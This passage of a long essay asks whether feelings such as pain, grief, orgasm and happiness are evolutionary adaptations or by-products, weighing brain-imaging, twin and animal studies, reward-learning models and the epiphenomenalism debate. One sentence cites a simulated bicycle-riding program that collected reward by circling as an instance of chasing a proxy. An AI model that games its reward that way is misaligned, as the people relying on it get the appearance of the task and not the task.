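A brain circuit reused for a new purpose may keep features that suited only its original one. If the distress of losing a companion developed from the distress of injury, that would explain why people describe both as pain, even though only injury damages tissue.

The idea is plausible because social loss was dangerous. A young mammal separated from its mother could easily die, and a circuit that already produced distress and a strong urge to act would have been a convenient starting point for a response to separation. In the late 1970s, Jaak Panksepp and colleagues found that small doses of opioids reduced the crying of puppies separated from their mothers. Opioids also relieve physical pain. But they cause drowsiness and pleasure too, and either could have quietened the puppies.

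In 2003 Naomi Eisenberger and colleagues scanned 13 people who believed they were playing a computer ball-tossing game with two others. When the other players stopped throwing them the ball, activity rose in part of the anterior cingulate cortex, a region that also responds to painful heat. People who reported more distress had more activity there. In 2011 Ethan Kross and colleagues tested 40 people who had recently been through an unwanted break-up. Looking at a photograph of the former partner activated some of the same areas as painful heat on the arm, including two associated with the sensory side of pain.

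But a scanner measures activity in small blocks of tissue that each contain many nerve cells, and two experiences can activate the same region through different cells. In 2014 Choong-Wan Woo, Kross and colleagues reanalysed the break-up data by looking at the pattern of activity across many blocks instead of the average level. They trained one program to recognise the pattern for painful heat and another for rejection. Each worked well for its own experience but could not detect the other, even within regions that both experiences had activated. The cingulate also responds to surprise, conflict and effort, so its activity during a ball game is not good evidence of pain.

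This result damages the claim that rejection and injury feel alike because the same brain activity produces both. It does less damage to the claim that the two feelings have a common evolutionary origin, because they could have become separate in the brain later, just as two bones of the middle ear descend from the jaw but are no longer part of it. The original overlap did not establish a common origin either, since unrelated functions can share a brain region. Nesse and Schulkin cite an analysis of 18 studies of psychological pain in which no region was active every time, though some overlapped with those for physical pain. They mention genetic evidence for a common origin in the summary of their article, but conclude in the text that no such evidence is yet known. The genetic variants that chronic pain shares with depression are not such evidence, because two traits can share genes without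 one having evolved from the other.

Low mood may have a different origin. A sick animal becomes listless and withdraws, which saves energy for its immune system. Nesse and Schulkin report that up to a third of patients treated with interferon, a chemical messenger of the immune system, become severely depressed, and some blame themselves or think of suicide. Low mood could therefore have evolved at least partly from the response to infection. They also think low mood is useful when effort is failing, because it makes people stop and reconsider. If so, it may be a reused feeling that still serves a purpose.

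Grief is a better candidate for a useless feeling. The pain of separation can send a child searching for a lost parent, but searching cannot bring back someone who has died. Nesse and Schulkin mention two views, that grief is useful and that it is a by-product of attachment. On the second view, selection favoured a strong bond with people who might come back, and that bond causes just as much pain when they can't.

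### Phantom limbs and cluster headaches

Many people who lose a limb continue to feel it, and it often hurts. A missing hand may seem to clench or burn. The pain can't protect a hand that is gone, and few of our ancestors can have survived an amputation, so natural selection is unlikely to have favored phantom pain itself. Researchers disagree about which mechanism goes wrong.

According to one account, phantom limb pain results from changes in the brain's map of the body. In 1995 Herta Flor and colleagues scanned 13 people who had lost an arm and found that the area responding to the lips had shifted towards the area that once served the hand. The larger the shift, the worse the phantom pain. On this account, the brain's ability to adjust its map through experience is useful, but losing a limb pushes the adjustment too far, and the pain is a by-product.

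Later evidence has weakened this explanation. In 2013 Tamar Makin and colleagues found that people with more phantom pain had more activity in the old hand area when they tried to move the missing hand, as if the map had survived. In 2025 Hunter Schone, Makin and colleagues reported on three people they had scanned before and after an arm amputation, in some cases years after. The maps of the hand and lips had barely changed. The group was small, but the researchers could compare each person's maps from before and after the amputation, which was not possible with Flor's patients.

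The rival account is that phantom pain starts in the damaged nerves. This fits the relief that lidocaine can bring when doctors apply it beside the spine, which a rearranged brain alone would not explain. If so, phantom pain could be an extreme result of the sensitisation that protects a wounded animal. It could equally be simple damage, since a cut nerve can sprout a tangle of fibres that fire without a stimulus. Phantom pain would be a malfunction in either case, but only in the first would it be connected to something that selection favoured.

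Cluster headache has no obvious use either. It causes excruciating pain around one eye for 15 minutes to three hours, sometimes several times a day for weeks. The eye waters, the nostril runs, and the person paces or rocks. Vincenzo Bonavita and Roberto De Simone, whom Contestabile cites, connect these attacks with the fight-or-flight response because the sufferer is agitated. They connect migraine with the behaviour of sick animals because the sufferer lies still in the dark.

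The comparison describes migraine fairly well, but agitation is weak evidence about the origin of cluster headache, since anyone in such pain might pace. The attacks also tend to return at the same hour and in the same season, which dangers usually don't. This timing suggests that the hypothalamus, which contains the brain's main clock, is involved, and scans during attacks have found activity there. Alternatively, the attack may trigger a normal reflex in the wrong circumstances. Grit in the eye causes pain and tears, and the tears wash it out. In cluster headache, the same nerves produce the pain and tears without any grit. That would explain the form of the attack without giving it a purpose, but not what sets it off.

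### The female orgasm

The best-documented dispute about whether a feeling is an adaptation concerns a pleasure, female orgasm. Male orgasm normally accompanies ejaculation, so its connection with reproduction is plain. Women can conceive without orgasm, but biologists have proposed about twenty ways it might still have helped them leave more offspring. For example, it might strengthen the bond with a partner, help a woman choose between partners, or draw sperm into the womb.

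The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd reviewed these proposals in *The Case of the Female Orgasm* (2005) and concluded that the evidence supported none of them. In the 32 studies she collected, which covered more than 70 years, only about a quarter of women often reached orgasm from intercourse alone, and between 5 and 10 per cent never had orgasms. If orgasm had evolved to reward women for intercourse or to help them conceive, it should happen more reliably during intercourse, but women reach it much more reliably by stimulating the clitoris directly.

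Lloyd particularly criticized the evidence that orgasm draws in sperm. In 1993 Robin Baker and Mark Bellis had collected the fluid that flowed out after intercourse to estimate how much sperm women retained. But 93 of the 127 samples came from one woman, so the data could not support a conclusion about women in general.

Lloyd defended an explanation of female orgasm that the anthropologist Donald Symons proposed in 1979. The clitoris and the penis develop from the same tissue in the early embryo. Selection strongly favoured the nerves and reflexes of orgasm in males, because males without them left few offspring, and females developed them as a by-product. The usual comparison is with male nipples, which are a by-product of selection for nipples in females. The account explains why orgasm varies so much between women and depends so little on intercourse. Lloyd stressed that a by-product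 can still matter a great deal to the people who have it.

Twin studies have provided evidence for both sides. They suggest that genes account for roughly a third of the variation in how often women reach orgasm during intercourse, and somewhat more during masturbation. We might expect such variation if selection had not acted on the trait, though adaptations also vary. In 2011 Brendan Zietsch and Pekka Santtila tested the by-product account more directly. They reasoned that if women have orgasms because of genes selected in men, brothers and sisters should resemble each other in how easily they reach orgasm. They found almost no resemblance in a large Finnish sample. Kim Wallen, Lloyd and a colleague replied that the questions had measured different things, mainly speed in men and ease or frequency in women. They also argued that strong selection leaves little variation among men for their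 sisters to share. Both replies are reasonable, but the second makes the by-product account harder to test, because a lack of resemblance no longer counts against it.

In 2016, Mihaela Pavlicev and Günter Wagner proposed a different history, in which female orgasm descends from a reflex that once released eggs from the ovary. In cats, rabbits and some other mammals, intercourse still triggers this release through a surge of hormones. Women release an egg about once a month whether or not they have intercourse, but their orgasms still come with a surge of some of the same hormones. Pavlicev and Wagner compared mammals across the family tree and concluded that ovulation triggered by intercourse evolved before the regular cycle. They suggested that the reflex persisted after ovulation no longer depended on it.

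Anatomy fits the proposal. In mammals that ovulate in response to intercourse, the clitoris usually lies in or close to the passage where the penis stimulates it. In mammals that ovulate automatically, it tends to lie further away. This greater distance could explain why intercourse often fails to produce orgasm in women.

In 2019 Pavlicev, Wagner and colleagues tested the idea on rabbits. For two weeks they gave some females fluoxetine, an antidepressant that often makes orgasm harder for women to reach, and then let them mate. The treated rabbits released about 30 per cent fewer eggs than untreated ones. To check whether the drug had damaged the ovaries, in another experiment the researchers triggered ovulation with a hormone injection, which bypasses the brain. Fluoxetine then made little difference, so the drug seems to weaken the signal that runs from mating through the brain to the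 ovary.

The experiment shows that fluoxetine interferes with ovulation in rabbits and orgasm in women. This is expected if the two share an origin, but fluoxetine changes serotonin activity throughout the nervous system, so it could disrupt two unrelated processes. Nobody knows whether a mating rabbit feels anything resembling orgasm, so the result is evidence about the reflex, not the pleasure. The hypothesis doesn't explain why the reflex survived for tens of millions of years after it lost its use. It may have survived because males still needed the same nerves, as Lloyd's account suggests. It may also have acquired a new use, such as strengthening bonds.

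Lloyd argues that selection never favoured orgasm in females, whereas Pavlicev and Wagner argue that it once favoured a forerunner that made conception possible. On either account, orgasm need not help women reproduce today. In 2013 Zietsch and Santtila studied several thousand Finnish women and found almost no relation between how often they had orgasms and how many children they had. But modern women can use contraception, so orgasm could have helped their ancestors reproduce by leading to more frequent intercourse, even if it had no detectable effect on how many children the Finnish women had.

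## Must an evolved feeling make sense for survival?

A feeling can be an adaptation even if it does nothing for survival or reproduction today. It can even shorten lives, if it increased reproduction enough in the past.

### Where survival is the wrong test

Selection favours survival only as a means to reproduction. Suppose a mother who would go on to have three more children sees her hut on fire with a child inside. If she goes in, she has a 1 in 10 chance of dying, so she loses 0.3 future children on average. But she saves one child, assuming the rescue always succeeds. A fear for her child strong enough to send her in could therefore spread, even though it makes her less likely to survive.

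Selection also works on averages. According to Tooby and Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, it depends on a trait's effect added up across the species and over many generations. A feeling might, for example, raise the number of surviving offspring by 2 per cent in nine generations out of ten and lower it by 5 per cent in the tenth. Relative to everyone else, the people who have it would increase by a factor of 1.02⁹ × 0.95, or about 1.14, every ten generations. The feeling would be an adaptation even though it left the tenth generation worse off.

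Finally, an animal can respond only to what it can sense. The urge to breathe comes mainly from carbon dioxide building up in the blood, much less from a shortage of oxygen. For our ancestors the two nearly always went together, so a buildup of carbon dioxide was a good sign of low oxygen. But a swimmer who breathes fast and deeply before a dive gets rid of carbon dioxide without storing much extra oxygen, and may faint under water before feeling any strong need for air.

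### Carrying out adaptations

Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, argue that present conditions cannot explain why an animal has its traits, because they came too late to cause those traits. If a trait is still useful, that is because the present resembles the past in the ways that matter to it. Animals pursue goals such as keeping warm, and Tooby and Cosmides warn against treating them as if they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible. They later summed this up by calling organisms "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". In their example of a woman salting her eggs, they would ask what kind of liking for salt people have inherited, and how it matched the body's needs and the supply of salt in the past, rather than how salting the eggs increases her fitness.

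In *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, compares evolved traits to a screwdriver. A cross-head screwdriver does not change shape to fit a flat-head screw, even though its designer meant it to turn screws. The designer's plan explains why the screwdriver exists, but the tool itself has only a shape, and the result may be a cut hand. Similarly, taste buds exist because, over a long history, ancestors who liked sugar ate it and reproduced. People inherit a molecular sensor connected to circuits for reinforcement, which today may lead them to eat too much chocolate and perhaps have fewer children. Yudkowsky and Grognor point out in *Adaptation Executors* that if taste tracked fitness, people with too many calories and too few vitamins would begin to find lettuce delicious.

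One objection is that this confuses two levels of explanation. A chess computer only carries out instructions, yet it makes sense to say that it is trying to win. Similarly, animals might use their adaptations to maximise the fitness they would be expected to have in their ancestors' environment. The two descriptions predict the same behaviour in familiar surroundings, but they differ when conditions change. A chess program scores each position by its prospects of winning, even if no one has met that position before. People have no similar mechanism for scoring a cheeseburger by its effect on how many grandchildren they will have, and someone who knows what sugar does to the body still enjoys it.

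### A penalty for thirst

Even when conditions stay the same, the feelings that serve an animal best may not match fitness. Singh, Lewis and Barto studied this in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), using a simulated creature on a grid of 36 squares divided by walls into four rooms. One corner held food and another held water. The creature's fitness was the number of times it ate. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but the creature could not eat while thirsty, and after each drink it had a 10 per cent chance at every step of becoming thirsty again.

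The creature learned during its life by a more elaborate relative of the hot-stove rule. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a fixed score to every combination of hunger and thirst, and counted the meals over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. These were the scores in the best one:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Just fed | +1.0 | +0.5 |

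The creature was hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, the reward is 0.04 lower when the creature is thirsty, although water was worth nothing in itself. Every reward function that beat the best one based on meals alone also penalised thirst. When the penalty was too large, creatures stayed well watered but did not eat enough.

A creature rewarded only for eating would eventually discover that it needed water if it had unlimited time and complete information. Real learners have short lives and limited senses, and rewarding them for useful steps, such as drinking, can make up for both. Singh, Lewis and colleagues demonstrated this in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* with a simulated bird that hunted for a worm at the end of one of three corridors. The bird could not see the worm until reaching it. Whenever it ate one, another appeared at the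 end of a different corridor. The bird planned its moves using only what it could sense at that moment, so it could not take into account which corridors it had just searched.

| What the bird found rewarding | Average worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating | 1.1 |
| Nothing, so that it moved at random | 60.5 |
| Eating and, with a much larger weight, doing what it had not done recently in that place | 408.7 |

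Fitness here was the number of worms eaten, and a bird rewarded for exactly that ate almost none. The gap is partly a result of the experiment's design. This bird always followed its current plan, and an occasional random move would probably have rescued it. The researchers also chose which kinds of reward to try. Still, a reward can compensate for a learner's limitations, as Sorg, Singh and Lewis also argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. The successful bird ate so well because of its urge to explore, even though that urge could look useless to someone watching it hurry down an empty corridor.

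### Happiness that ignores prosperity

The economists Luis Rayo and Gary Becker reached a similar conclusion by mathematics. Rayo and Becker (2005), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, treat happiness as an instrument for comparing actions. A person looking for fruit chooses an action x, such as climbing a certain tree, and brings home a harvest of

y = E[y | x] + z

where E[y | x] is the average harvest from that action and z is luck. The harvest produces happiness V(y), and the person chooses the action with the highest expected happiness.

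The instrument has two limits. Happiness cannot leave a fixed range, here 0 to 1, because a brain has a finite number of cells. The person also cannot tell two actions apart if their expected happiness differs by less than a small amount, ε.

Rayo and Becker then work out which V leads to the largest harvests. With an unlimited range, happiness could rise so steeply with the harvest that every difference would be noticeable. Within a fixed range, happiness that rises steeply in one place has to be nearly flat elsewhere, so the steep part should be where it helps the person tell the best action from others that are almost as good. In the model, the best V jumps once, from 0 to 1, at a threshold ŷ. As ε shrinks, ŷ approaches the average harvest from the best action.

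Suppose the best tree gives one more fruit on average than the next best, and luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. The table shows the difference in expected happiness between the two trees.

| How happiness depends on the harvest | Poor season (10 fruits or 9) | Rich season (50 fruits or 49) |
|---|---|---|
| Rises evenly from 0 to 100 fruits | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Jumps at 9.5 fruits | 0.20 | Almost 0 |
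| Jumps at 49.5 fruits | Almost 0 | 0.20 |

If ε is 0.05, a person with the even scale can never tell which tree is better. A person with a fixed jump can tell in only one of the seasons, but if the jump moves with the season, it works in both. The threshold should therefore follow whatever best predicts the harvest. In one version of the model, where a person's luck carries over from one period to the next and good and bad years affect everybody, the threshold is

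ŷₜ = yₜ₋₁ + (ȳₜ − ȳₜ₋₁)

where yₜ₋₁ is the person's previous harvest and ȳ is the average harvest among their neighbours. If the person's harvest rises from 10 to 12 while the average rises from 10 to 15, the threshold is 15, and the person is unhappy despite having more food. If all the harvests then stay the same, the threshold falls to 12 and the unhappiness ends.

Once people in the model are choosing well, their happiness depends only on luck and does not rise with lasting prosperity. Happiness is then a poor measure of their chances of survival, but a good guide to choosing trees. The all-or-nothing jump is less realistic. It follows from the assumption that strong feelings within the range have no downside. If they do have one, the best V is a smooth S-shaped curve. The account also fits satisfaction better than pain, because a burn does the same damage whatever happened last week.

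Economists already knew that people get used to their income and compare it with other people's, so the model's agreement with those facts only weakly supports it. More surprisingly, it predicts that people also get used to their neighbours' success. Someone whose neighbour has always been richer should mind less than someone whose neighbour has just become richer.

### When the feeling becomes the goal

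In these models, a feeling that looks odd still helps the learner to reproduce. In *The value of consciousness*, Moncoucy, Dołęga, Tallon-Baudry and Cleeremans argue that some feelings no longer serve reproduction at all. Once an animal is motivated by a feeling that roughly tracks fitness, it can pursue that feeling in any way, including ways that do nothing for its fitness. They compare this to Goodhart's law in economics, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

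Moncoucy and colleagues first give the example of sugar, but an old adaptation in new surroundings is enough to explain its appeal. Risky sport is a better example. BASE jumpers, who parachute off cliffs, risk their lives, and the researchers say they do it because they find the experience rewarding in itself.

Moncoucy and colleagues conclude that feelings are not mere by-products of brain activity, because people aim at the feeling and not at stimulating their opioid receptors. This does not follow so easily, because pursuing any proxy can fail to achieve what it stood for, whether or not the proxy is felt. The program that rode a simulated bicycle in circles also collected its reward without getting anywhere, and we can explain that without supposing it felt anything.

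Enjoyment of pain is harder to explain than a taste for sugar, because people seek out a sensation they normally avoid. The psychologist Paul Rozin calls this "benign masochism". In 1980 Rozin and Deborah Schiller reported that people who like chilli still feel the burn that others avoid, but have come to enjoy it. Dogs and pigs in a Mexican village ate scraps seasoned with chilli but did not come to prefer them. In 2013 Rozin and colleagues asked people about 29 normally unpleasant experiences, such as sad films, frightening rides and painful massages. Many people enjoyed them, often most when the intensity was just below the limit of what they could bear.

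According to Rozin, the body reacts as if it were in danger while the person knows they are safe, and the person enjoys this mastery over the body. That would explain why people who love chilli do not enjoy touching hot stoves. It leaves open why the mastery is pleasant and whether enjoying it ever helped anyone to reproduce.

### A hidden benefit can always be proposed

Someone who thinks that all feelings serve reproduction can reply that these pleasures have hidden benefits. Chilli might kill bacteria in food, and dangerous sports might impress potential partners. There is some evidence for the second idea. In 2010, Richard Ronay and William von Hippel reported that young male skateboarders took more risks in front of an attractive woman than in front of a man. But that result doesn't show why the thrill evolved. Moncoucy and colleagues answer that such benefits may have come later, just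 as feathers first kept animals warm and only later helped them fly. They add that only evidence can settle each case.

A story about evolutionary benefits can fit almost any observation. In *Pain and Unintelligent Design*, for example, the philosopher Colin McGinn suggests that pain is so severe because it works like an insurance policy: a broken limb meant death for most of our ancestors, so it was safer to have more pain than seemed necessary. This resembles Nesse's smoke detector principle, but McGinn doesn't calculate the harms involved. He extends the idea to heartbreak, which he says is agonising because failing to reproduce is a catastrophe for the genes. If heartbreak were mild, the same reasoning could explain that too, since a person who recovers quickly can find another partner. McGinn admits he is still puzzled that pain hurts as much as it does.

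In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked this way of reasoning in a paper named after the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice. Spandrels are the tapering spaces where rounded arches meet beneath a dome. Setting a dome on arches unavoidably creates them, though mosaics fill them so well that a visitor might think the architect had put them there for the pictures. Gould and Lewontin accepted that selection was the most important cause of evolution. But they objected that many biologists divided an animal into separate traits, invented a use for each, and invented another when the first failed, without considering that the trait might be a by-product or a result of chance.

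One of Gould and Lewontin's examples was David Barash's study of mountain bluebirds. Barash placed a stuffed male near two nests while the resident males were away, then did so twice more at ten-day intervals. The returning males attacked the dummy and their own mates most on the first occasion, before any eggs were laid. Barash concluded that the males were guarding against raising another male's young, a danger that had passed once the eggs were laid. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males might simply have got used to the dummy. Showing it to other pairs for the first time after the eggs were laid would have distinguished the two explanations. When other researchers repeated the work with a related species, they found no sign of the behaviour Barash had described.

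The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith clarified the dispute in 2001 by separating three views that people call adaptationism:

- Empirical adaptationism is the claim that selection is so powerful that biologists can predict most traits from their usefulness alone.
- Explanatory adaptationism holds that the central problem in biology is why living things are so well suited to their surroundings, and that selection solves it, however many traits have other causes.
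- Methodological adaptationism is advice to look for a function first, because this is a good way to make discoveries.

A biologist can accept one of these views and reject the others. Burnham and Phelan (2023) come close to the empirical view in *Biological welfare economics*, where they write that selection shaped all human emotions for the "sole purpose" of reproductive success. SCN9A mutations cause attacks of burning pain, which selection works against. These attacks are a problem for the empirical view if it covers feelings in general, but not for the explanatory view, which is concerned with traits that look well designed. The methodological view justifies proposing that chilli or heartbreak has a hidden benefit, but it doesn't justify believing this before anyone has tested it.

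### What a test requires

Tooby and Cosmides argue against testing whether a feeling evolved for survival by counting the children of people who have more or less of it, because selection today can shape only future generations. They prefer the criteria of the biologist George Williams, who looked for efficiency, economy and precision in how a trait does its job. They also quote an opponent, Austin Hughes, who wrote in 1987 that appealing to past advantages was "very weak methodologically". Tooby and Cosmides are right that past selection is what shaped today's traits, but Hughes had a point about evidence, because nobody can observe the past directly. A claim about past advantages is therefore testable only if it predicts something that researchers can check now and would not equally expect if the feeling were a by-product or due to chance.

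The idea that chilli protects against bacteria can be tested, and later evidence counts against it. In 1998 Jennifer Billing and Paul Sherman found that meat recipes from hotter countries, where food spoils faster, contained more spices. In 2021 Lindell Bromham and colleagues analysed 33,750 recipes from 70 cuisines and found that temperature no longer explained the use of spices once they accounted for similarities between neighbouring cuisines. Spicier cuisines were associated with poorer health, but also with more deaths in car accidents, which bacteria in food cannot explain.

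Nausea in early pregnancy is a more promising case. It fails a simple survival test because it makes a woman eat less while she is supporting an embryo. In 2000 Samuel Flaxman and Paul Sherman argued that it protects the embryo and the mother from toxins and infections in food. If so, nausea should be worst while the embryo's organs are forming, and women should avoid risky foods. Both predictions fit the evidence. Women's aversions were strongest to meat, fish, poultry and eggs, which carry the most infections without refrigeration. Flaxman and Sherman also found reports of seven traditional societies without pregnancy sickness, and these were more likely than others to live mainly on plants.

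The hypothesis also predicts that women with nausea should lose fewer pregnancies. In 2016 Stefanie Hinkle and colleagues reported that among 797 women who had miscarried before, those with nausea had about half the risk of another loss. But we would expect the same result if nausea were a by-product. Hormones from the placenta seem to cause much of the nausea, and a failing pregnancy may produce less of them, so nausea could be a sign of a healthy pregnancy without protecting it.

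One way to test the two explanations is to relieve the nausea without changing the hormones. Doctors have done this for decades with a combination of an antihistamine and vitamin B6, and large studies have found no increase in birth defects. That is evidence against a large benefit today, but women with refrigerators and safe meat may no longer need the protection. The pattern of food aversions is better evidence about the past, because if the aversions were only a side effect of hormones, they would not have to be stronger for meat than for bread. However, pregnant women are often sensitive to smells, and cooked meat smells more strongly than bread, which could also explain the pattern.

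## If nerve signals do all the work, can selection explain how pain feels?

Nerve impulses seem to account for every step from a burn to the movement of the arm. If they do, the feeling of pain has no effect on what an animal does, so selection cannot favour it. Yet burns hurt and food is pleasant, as we would expect if selection had shaped these feelings.

### The whistle and the engine

In *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (1874), the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley compared an animal's consciousness to the whistle of a steam locomotive. The engine produces the sound, but the sound does not help turn the wheels. He thought the same was true of people, as The Spectator noted that November. In his view, when a man decides to pull his hand out of a fire, the decision he feels is only a sign of a change in his brain, and that change moves the hand. Philosophers now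 call this view epiphenomenalism. It holds that brain events cause experiences but experiences cause nothing physical.

A headless frog still makes movements that look purposeful. Huxley argued that if its spinal cord can do this mechanically, a whole brain might do everything else mechanically too. James pointed out in *Are We Automata?* (1879) that George Lewes had reasoned in the opposite direction. Lewes started from human brains, which feelings seem to guide, and concluded, like Pflüger, that the frog's spinal cord has some feeling too. James thought neither argument could refute the other.

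It is also hard to picture how a feeling could affect a nerve cell. James's *Principles of Psychology* (1890) quotes Charles Mercier, who challenged his readers to imagine "the idea of a beefsteak binding two molecules together". James replied that since David Hume it had been just as hard to picture anything else binding them. Scientists record which events regularly follow which, and they could do the same for feelings and movements.

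That reply is fair, but epiphenomenalists have a better reason for their view than the limits of imagination. In *The Nature of Subjective Experience* (McLaughlin and Sobrado, 2026), an interview, the philosopher Brian McLaughlin observes that physicists are looking for a complete theory of motion and have never needed to include pain in it. If pain were separate from the brain and moved a muscle, it would have to move atoms, so a complete theory of motion would have to include it.

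Epiphenomenalism also implies that the pain of a burn plays no part in making the patient say "it hurts", because it holds that feelings have no effects on the brain. The words would still be reliable, since the same brain events would cause both the pain and the words, but the patient would say the same thing without the pain. McLaughlin finds the view absurd, though he accepts that logic alone cannot rule it out.

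### James's reply

James thought that the facts about pleasure and pain counted against Huxley. He set out the argument in 1879 and repeated it almost word for word in 1890. The philosopher William Robinson (2014), in *James's Evolutionary Argument*, breaks it into steps, which in simpler words are:

1. Beneficial things mostly feel pleasant and harmful things mostly feel unpleasant.
2. If these feelings had no effect on behaviour, nothing would explain the match.
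3. If they do affect behaviour, natural selection can explain it.
4. So it is more reasonable to think that feelings affect behaviour than that they do not.

To support the first premise, James gives examples much like Spencer's, such as burns, poison and eating when hungry. He allows exceptions such as drunkenness, which many people enjoy even though it harms them, but says these involve experiences that are not vital or not universal. He also quotes the physiologist Adolf Fick's remark that if the rivers ran with alcohol, either everyone would hate it or selection would have given us nerves that could tolerate it.

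Suffocation illustrates the other two premises. If an animal enjoyed suffocating, and that enjoyment made it put its head under water, it would drown within four or five minutes. Selection would soon remove such animals. But if enjoyment had no effect on behavior, an animal could enjoy suffocating and still struggle to the surface, survive and breed normally. In the same way, burns might give "thrills of delight" and breathing might be agony, and selection could not correct either feeling because neither would change behavior.

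The third premise is Spencer's explanation. Alexander Klein (not the Klein who writes about pain asymbolia) reports in *William James's Objection to Epiphenomenalism* (2019) that James counted Spencer among the supporters of Huxley's theory. But Spencer's explanation depends on animals avoiding harmful things because those things feel bad, so nobody can consistently accept both that explanation and Huxley's theory.

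James had other evidence that feelings affect behaviour. People are barely conscious of their habits, which run smoothly without conscious attention, but before a dangerous leap, when the brain could settle on either course, consciousness is "agonisingly intense". He thought we should expect this if feelings help to guide our choices. An epiphenomenalist can answer that a hesitating brain is doing more work and so produces more feeling, as an engine under strain makes more noise. Epiphenomenalists have more trouble explaining the match between feelings and their usefulness.

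### How much luck would the match take?

The second premise assumes that the match is not a coincidence. In 2024 Brendan Zietsch, who had earlier compared orgasm in brothers and sisters, gave a rough figure for how lucky a coincidence it would be. He listed thirteen situations, including hunger, a cliff edge, a hotplate, a rich meal and a public victory. If each could equally well have felt pleasant, unpleasant or neutral, the chance of all thirteen feeling the way they do is

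(1/3)¹³ = 1/1,594,323

Zietsch calls this a crude illustration. A few exceptions would hardly matter, since the chance of at least eleven of the thirteen fitting is still only about 1 in 4,700. A bigger problem is that the calculation treats the thirteen feelings as independent, like separate throws of a three-sided die, and they may not be. If one brain process makes burns, hunger and rejection all unpleasant, then whatever determines how one of them feels also determines how the others feel.

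| Independent processes behind the thirteen feelings | Chance that all thirteen fit |
|---|---|
| 13 | 1 in 1,594,323 |
| 5 | 1 in 243 |
| 2 (one for threats, one for benefits) | 1 in 9 |

Nobody knows how many separate matches there are between how sensations feel and the behaviour that accompanies them. Painful heat and romantic rejection produce different patterns of brain activity, which suggests that several processes may be involved, but the unpleasantness in both could still have a common source. Mørch, in *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers*, counts two matches, one for pain and one for pleasure. She therefore claims only that the chance of a mismatch would have been more than a half, and perhaps much more, which she thinks is still enough to make an explanation worth looking for.

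Even the figure of one in 1.6 million would show only that something explains the match. The explanation could be a regular connection between brain processes and feelings, even if the feelings themselves have no effects.

### The polar bear's heavy coat

The philosopher Frank Jackson, who then believed that experiences have no physical effects, gave the best-known reply in 1982. A polar bear's thick coat keeps it warm, but the coat is also heavy and slows the bear down. Selection favoured thick coats because their warmth helped bears more than their weight hindered them. The weight was a by-product that selection never favoured. Feelings might likewise come with useful brain processes without being useful themselves.

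This defeats a simpler argument by the philosopher Karl Popper, who claimed in 1978 that if Huxley was right, the mind would be useless and so could not have evolved by natural selection. As Mørch says, useless traits do evolve, as by-products. Jackson has since given up epiphenomenalism, but the point about by-products still holds.

Calling feelings a by-product is less effective against James, who asked why harmful things feel bad, not just why animals feel anything. A warm coat is heavy because thicker fur contains more hair, and hair has weight, so anyone who knew about the fur could have predicted that the coat would be heavier. But nobody can look at a brain process that makes an animal withdraw from fire and see in the same way why it should produce pain instead of delight.

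Klein argues that James had a further answer. James explained other mental traits as by-products, including seasickness, the love of music and the extreme fear of heights. He thought this fear was a by-product because it varies enormously from person to person and does more obvious harm than good, since a climber needs a level head. A trait shaped by selection should be nearly universal and well designed.

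In Klein's reading, the pleasures and pains that go with vital needs pass this test because they have three features:

- They form an inborn pattern. Breaking a leg hurts more than pulling out a hair, today and next year, and in every culture.
- The pattern is systematically linked to states of the brain that register benefit or harm. The worse the damage, the worse the pain tends to be, and each kind of problem has its own feeling, such as thirst for a lack of water or a craving for salt when the blood has too little.
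- The pattern is nearly universal among people.

Klein takes much of the evidence from Grant Allen, whose *Physiological Aesthetics* (1877) catalogues many pains, from chapped lips to gallstones. Biologists still treat complexity and precision as signs of selection. They long suspected that the pecten, an intricate structure full of blood vessels in birds' eyes, was an adaptation, although they did not know what it did. The Australian triggerplant's column swings up and dabs pollen on a visiting insect, which works only if the column and petals have the right size and shape. Klein thinks a varied and finely graded set of feelings is as unlikely as these structures to have arisen by accident.

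But a by-product can take its complexity and precision from whatever produces it. James himself compared feeling, as Huxley saw it, to a shadow. A walker's shadow follows every movement of the arms and legs, though selection didn't shape the shadow. If the brain registers a broken leg more strongly than a lost hair, a feeling that simply reflected the brain's activity would be stronger too. A trait can also be universal without having been selected for, as the red colour of blood is.

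The match is also less precise than Klein suggests. Cluster headaches are among the worst pains known and do not signal an injury, while soldiers with severe wounds have reported no pain. Robinson doubts that selection would produce much precision. Once an injury hurts enough to make an animal avoid it, hurting by exactly the right amount adds little advantage.

Comparing feeling to a shadow explains why more damage goes with more feeling, but not why the feeling is bad. If a being felt mild delight at losing a hair and ecstasy at breaking a leg, its feelings would also increase with damage. James's original question of why burning doesn't feel delightful therefore remains, and Klein's evidence of complexity does not help much with it.

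### Is experience itself too complex to be a by-product?

In 2000 Shaun Nichols and Todd Grantham argued from a different kind of complexity, without trying to say what consciousness does. Biologists suspected that the pecten, a structure in birds' eyes, was an adaptation before they knew its function, so perhaps philosophers can treat consciousness the same way. A person at a stove sees the flame, hears the pan, smells the onions and feels the heat, all in one experience. Nichols and Grantham took this combining of information from several senses as a sign of a complicated system that selection had probably built.

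Zack Robinson, Corey Maley and Gualtiero Piccinini objected in 2015 that the complexity may belong to the brain. Brain cells have to combine the signals, and selection could have favoured them for doing so, since a cook who combines sight and smell will notice burning onions sooner. The experience might then be a by-product of that machinery. If the experience is unified, it may not have separate parts, and so not be complex in the way an eye is. Klein notes that James also thought the brain did the combining.

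Klein thinks James's own argument avoids this objection because it concerns a pattern that extends over a lifetime. He is right that a broken nail in childhood and a broken leg forty years later are two experiences and don't form an undivided whole. But the brain's responses to the two injuries also differ, so an epiphenomenalist can still say that the lifelong pattern arises in the brain and that the feelings only follow it.

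### What every theory takes for granted

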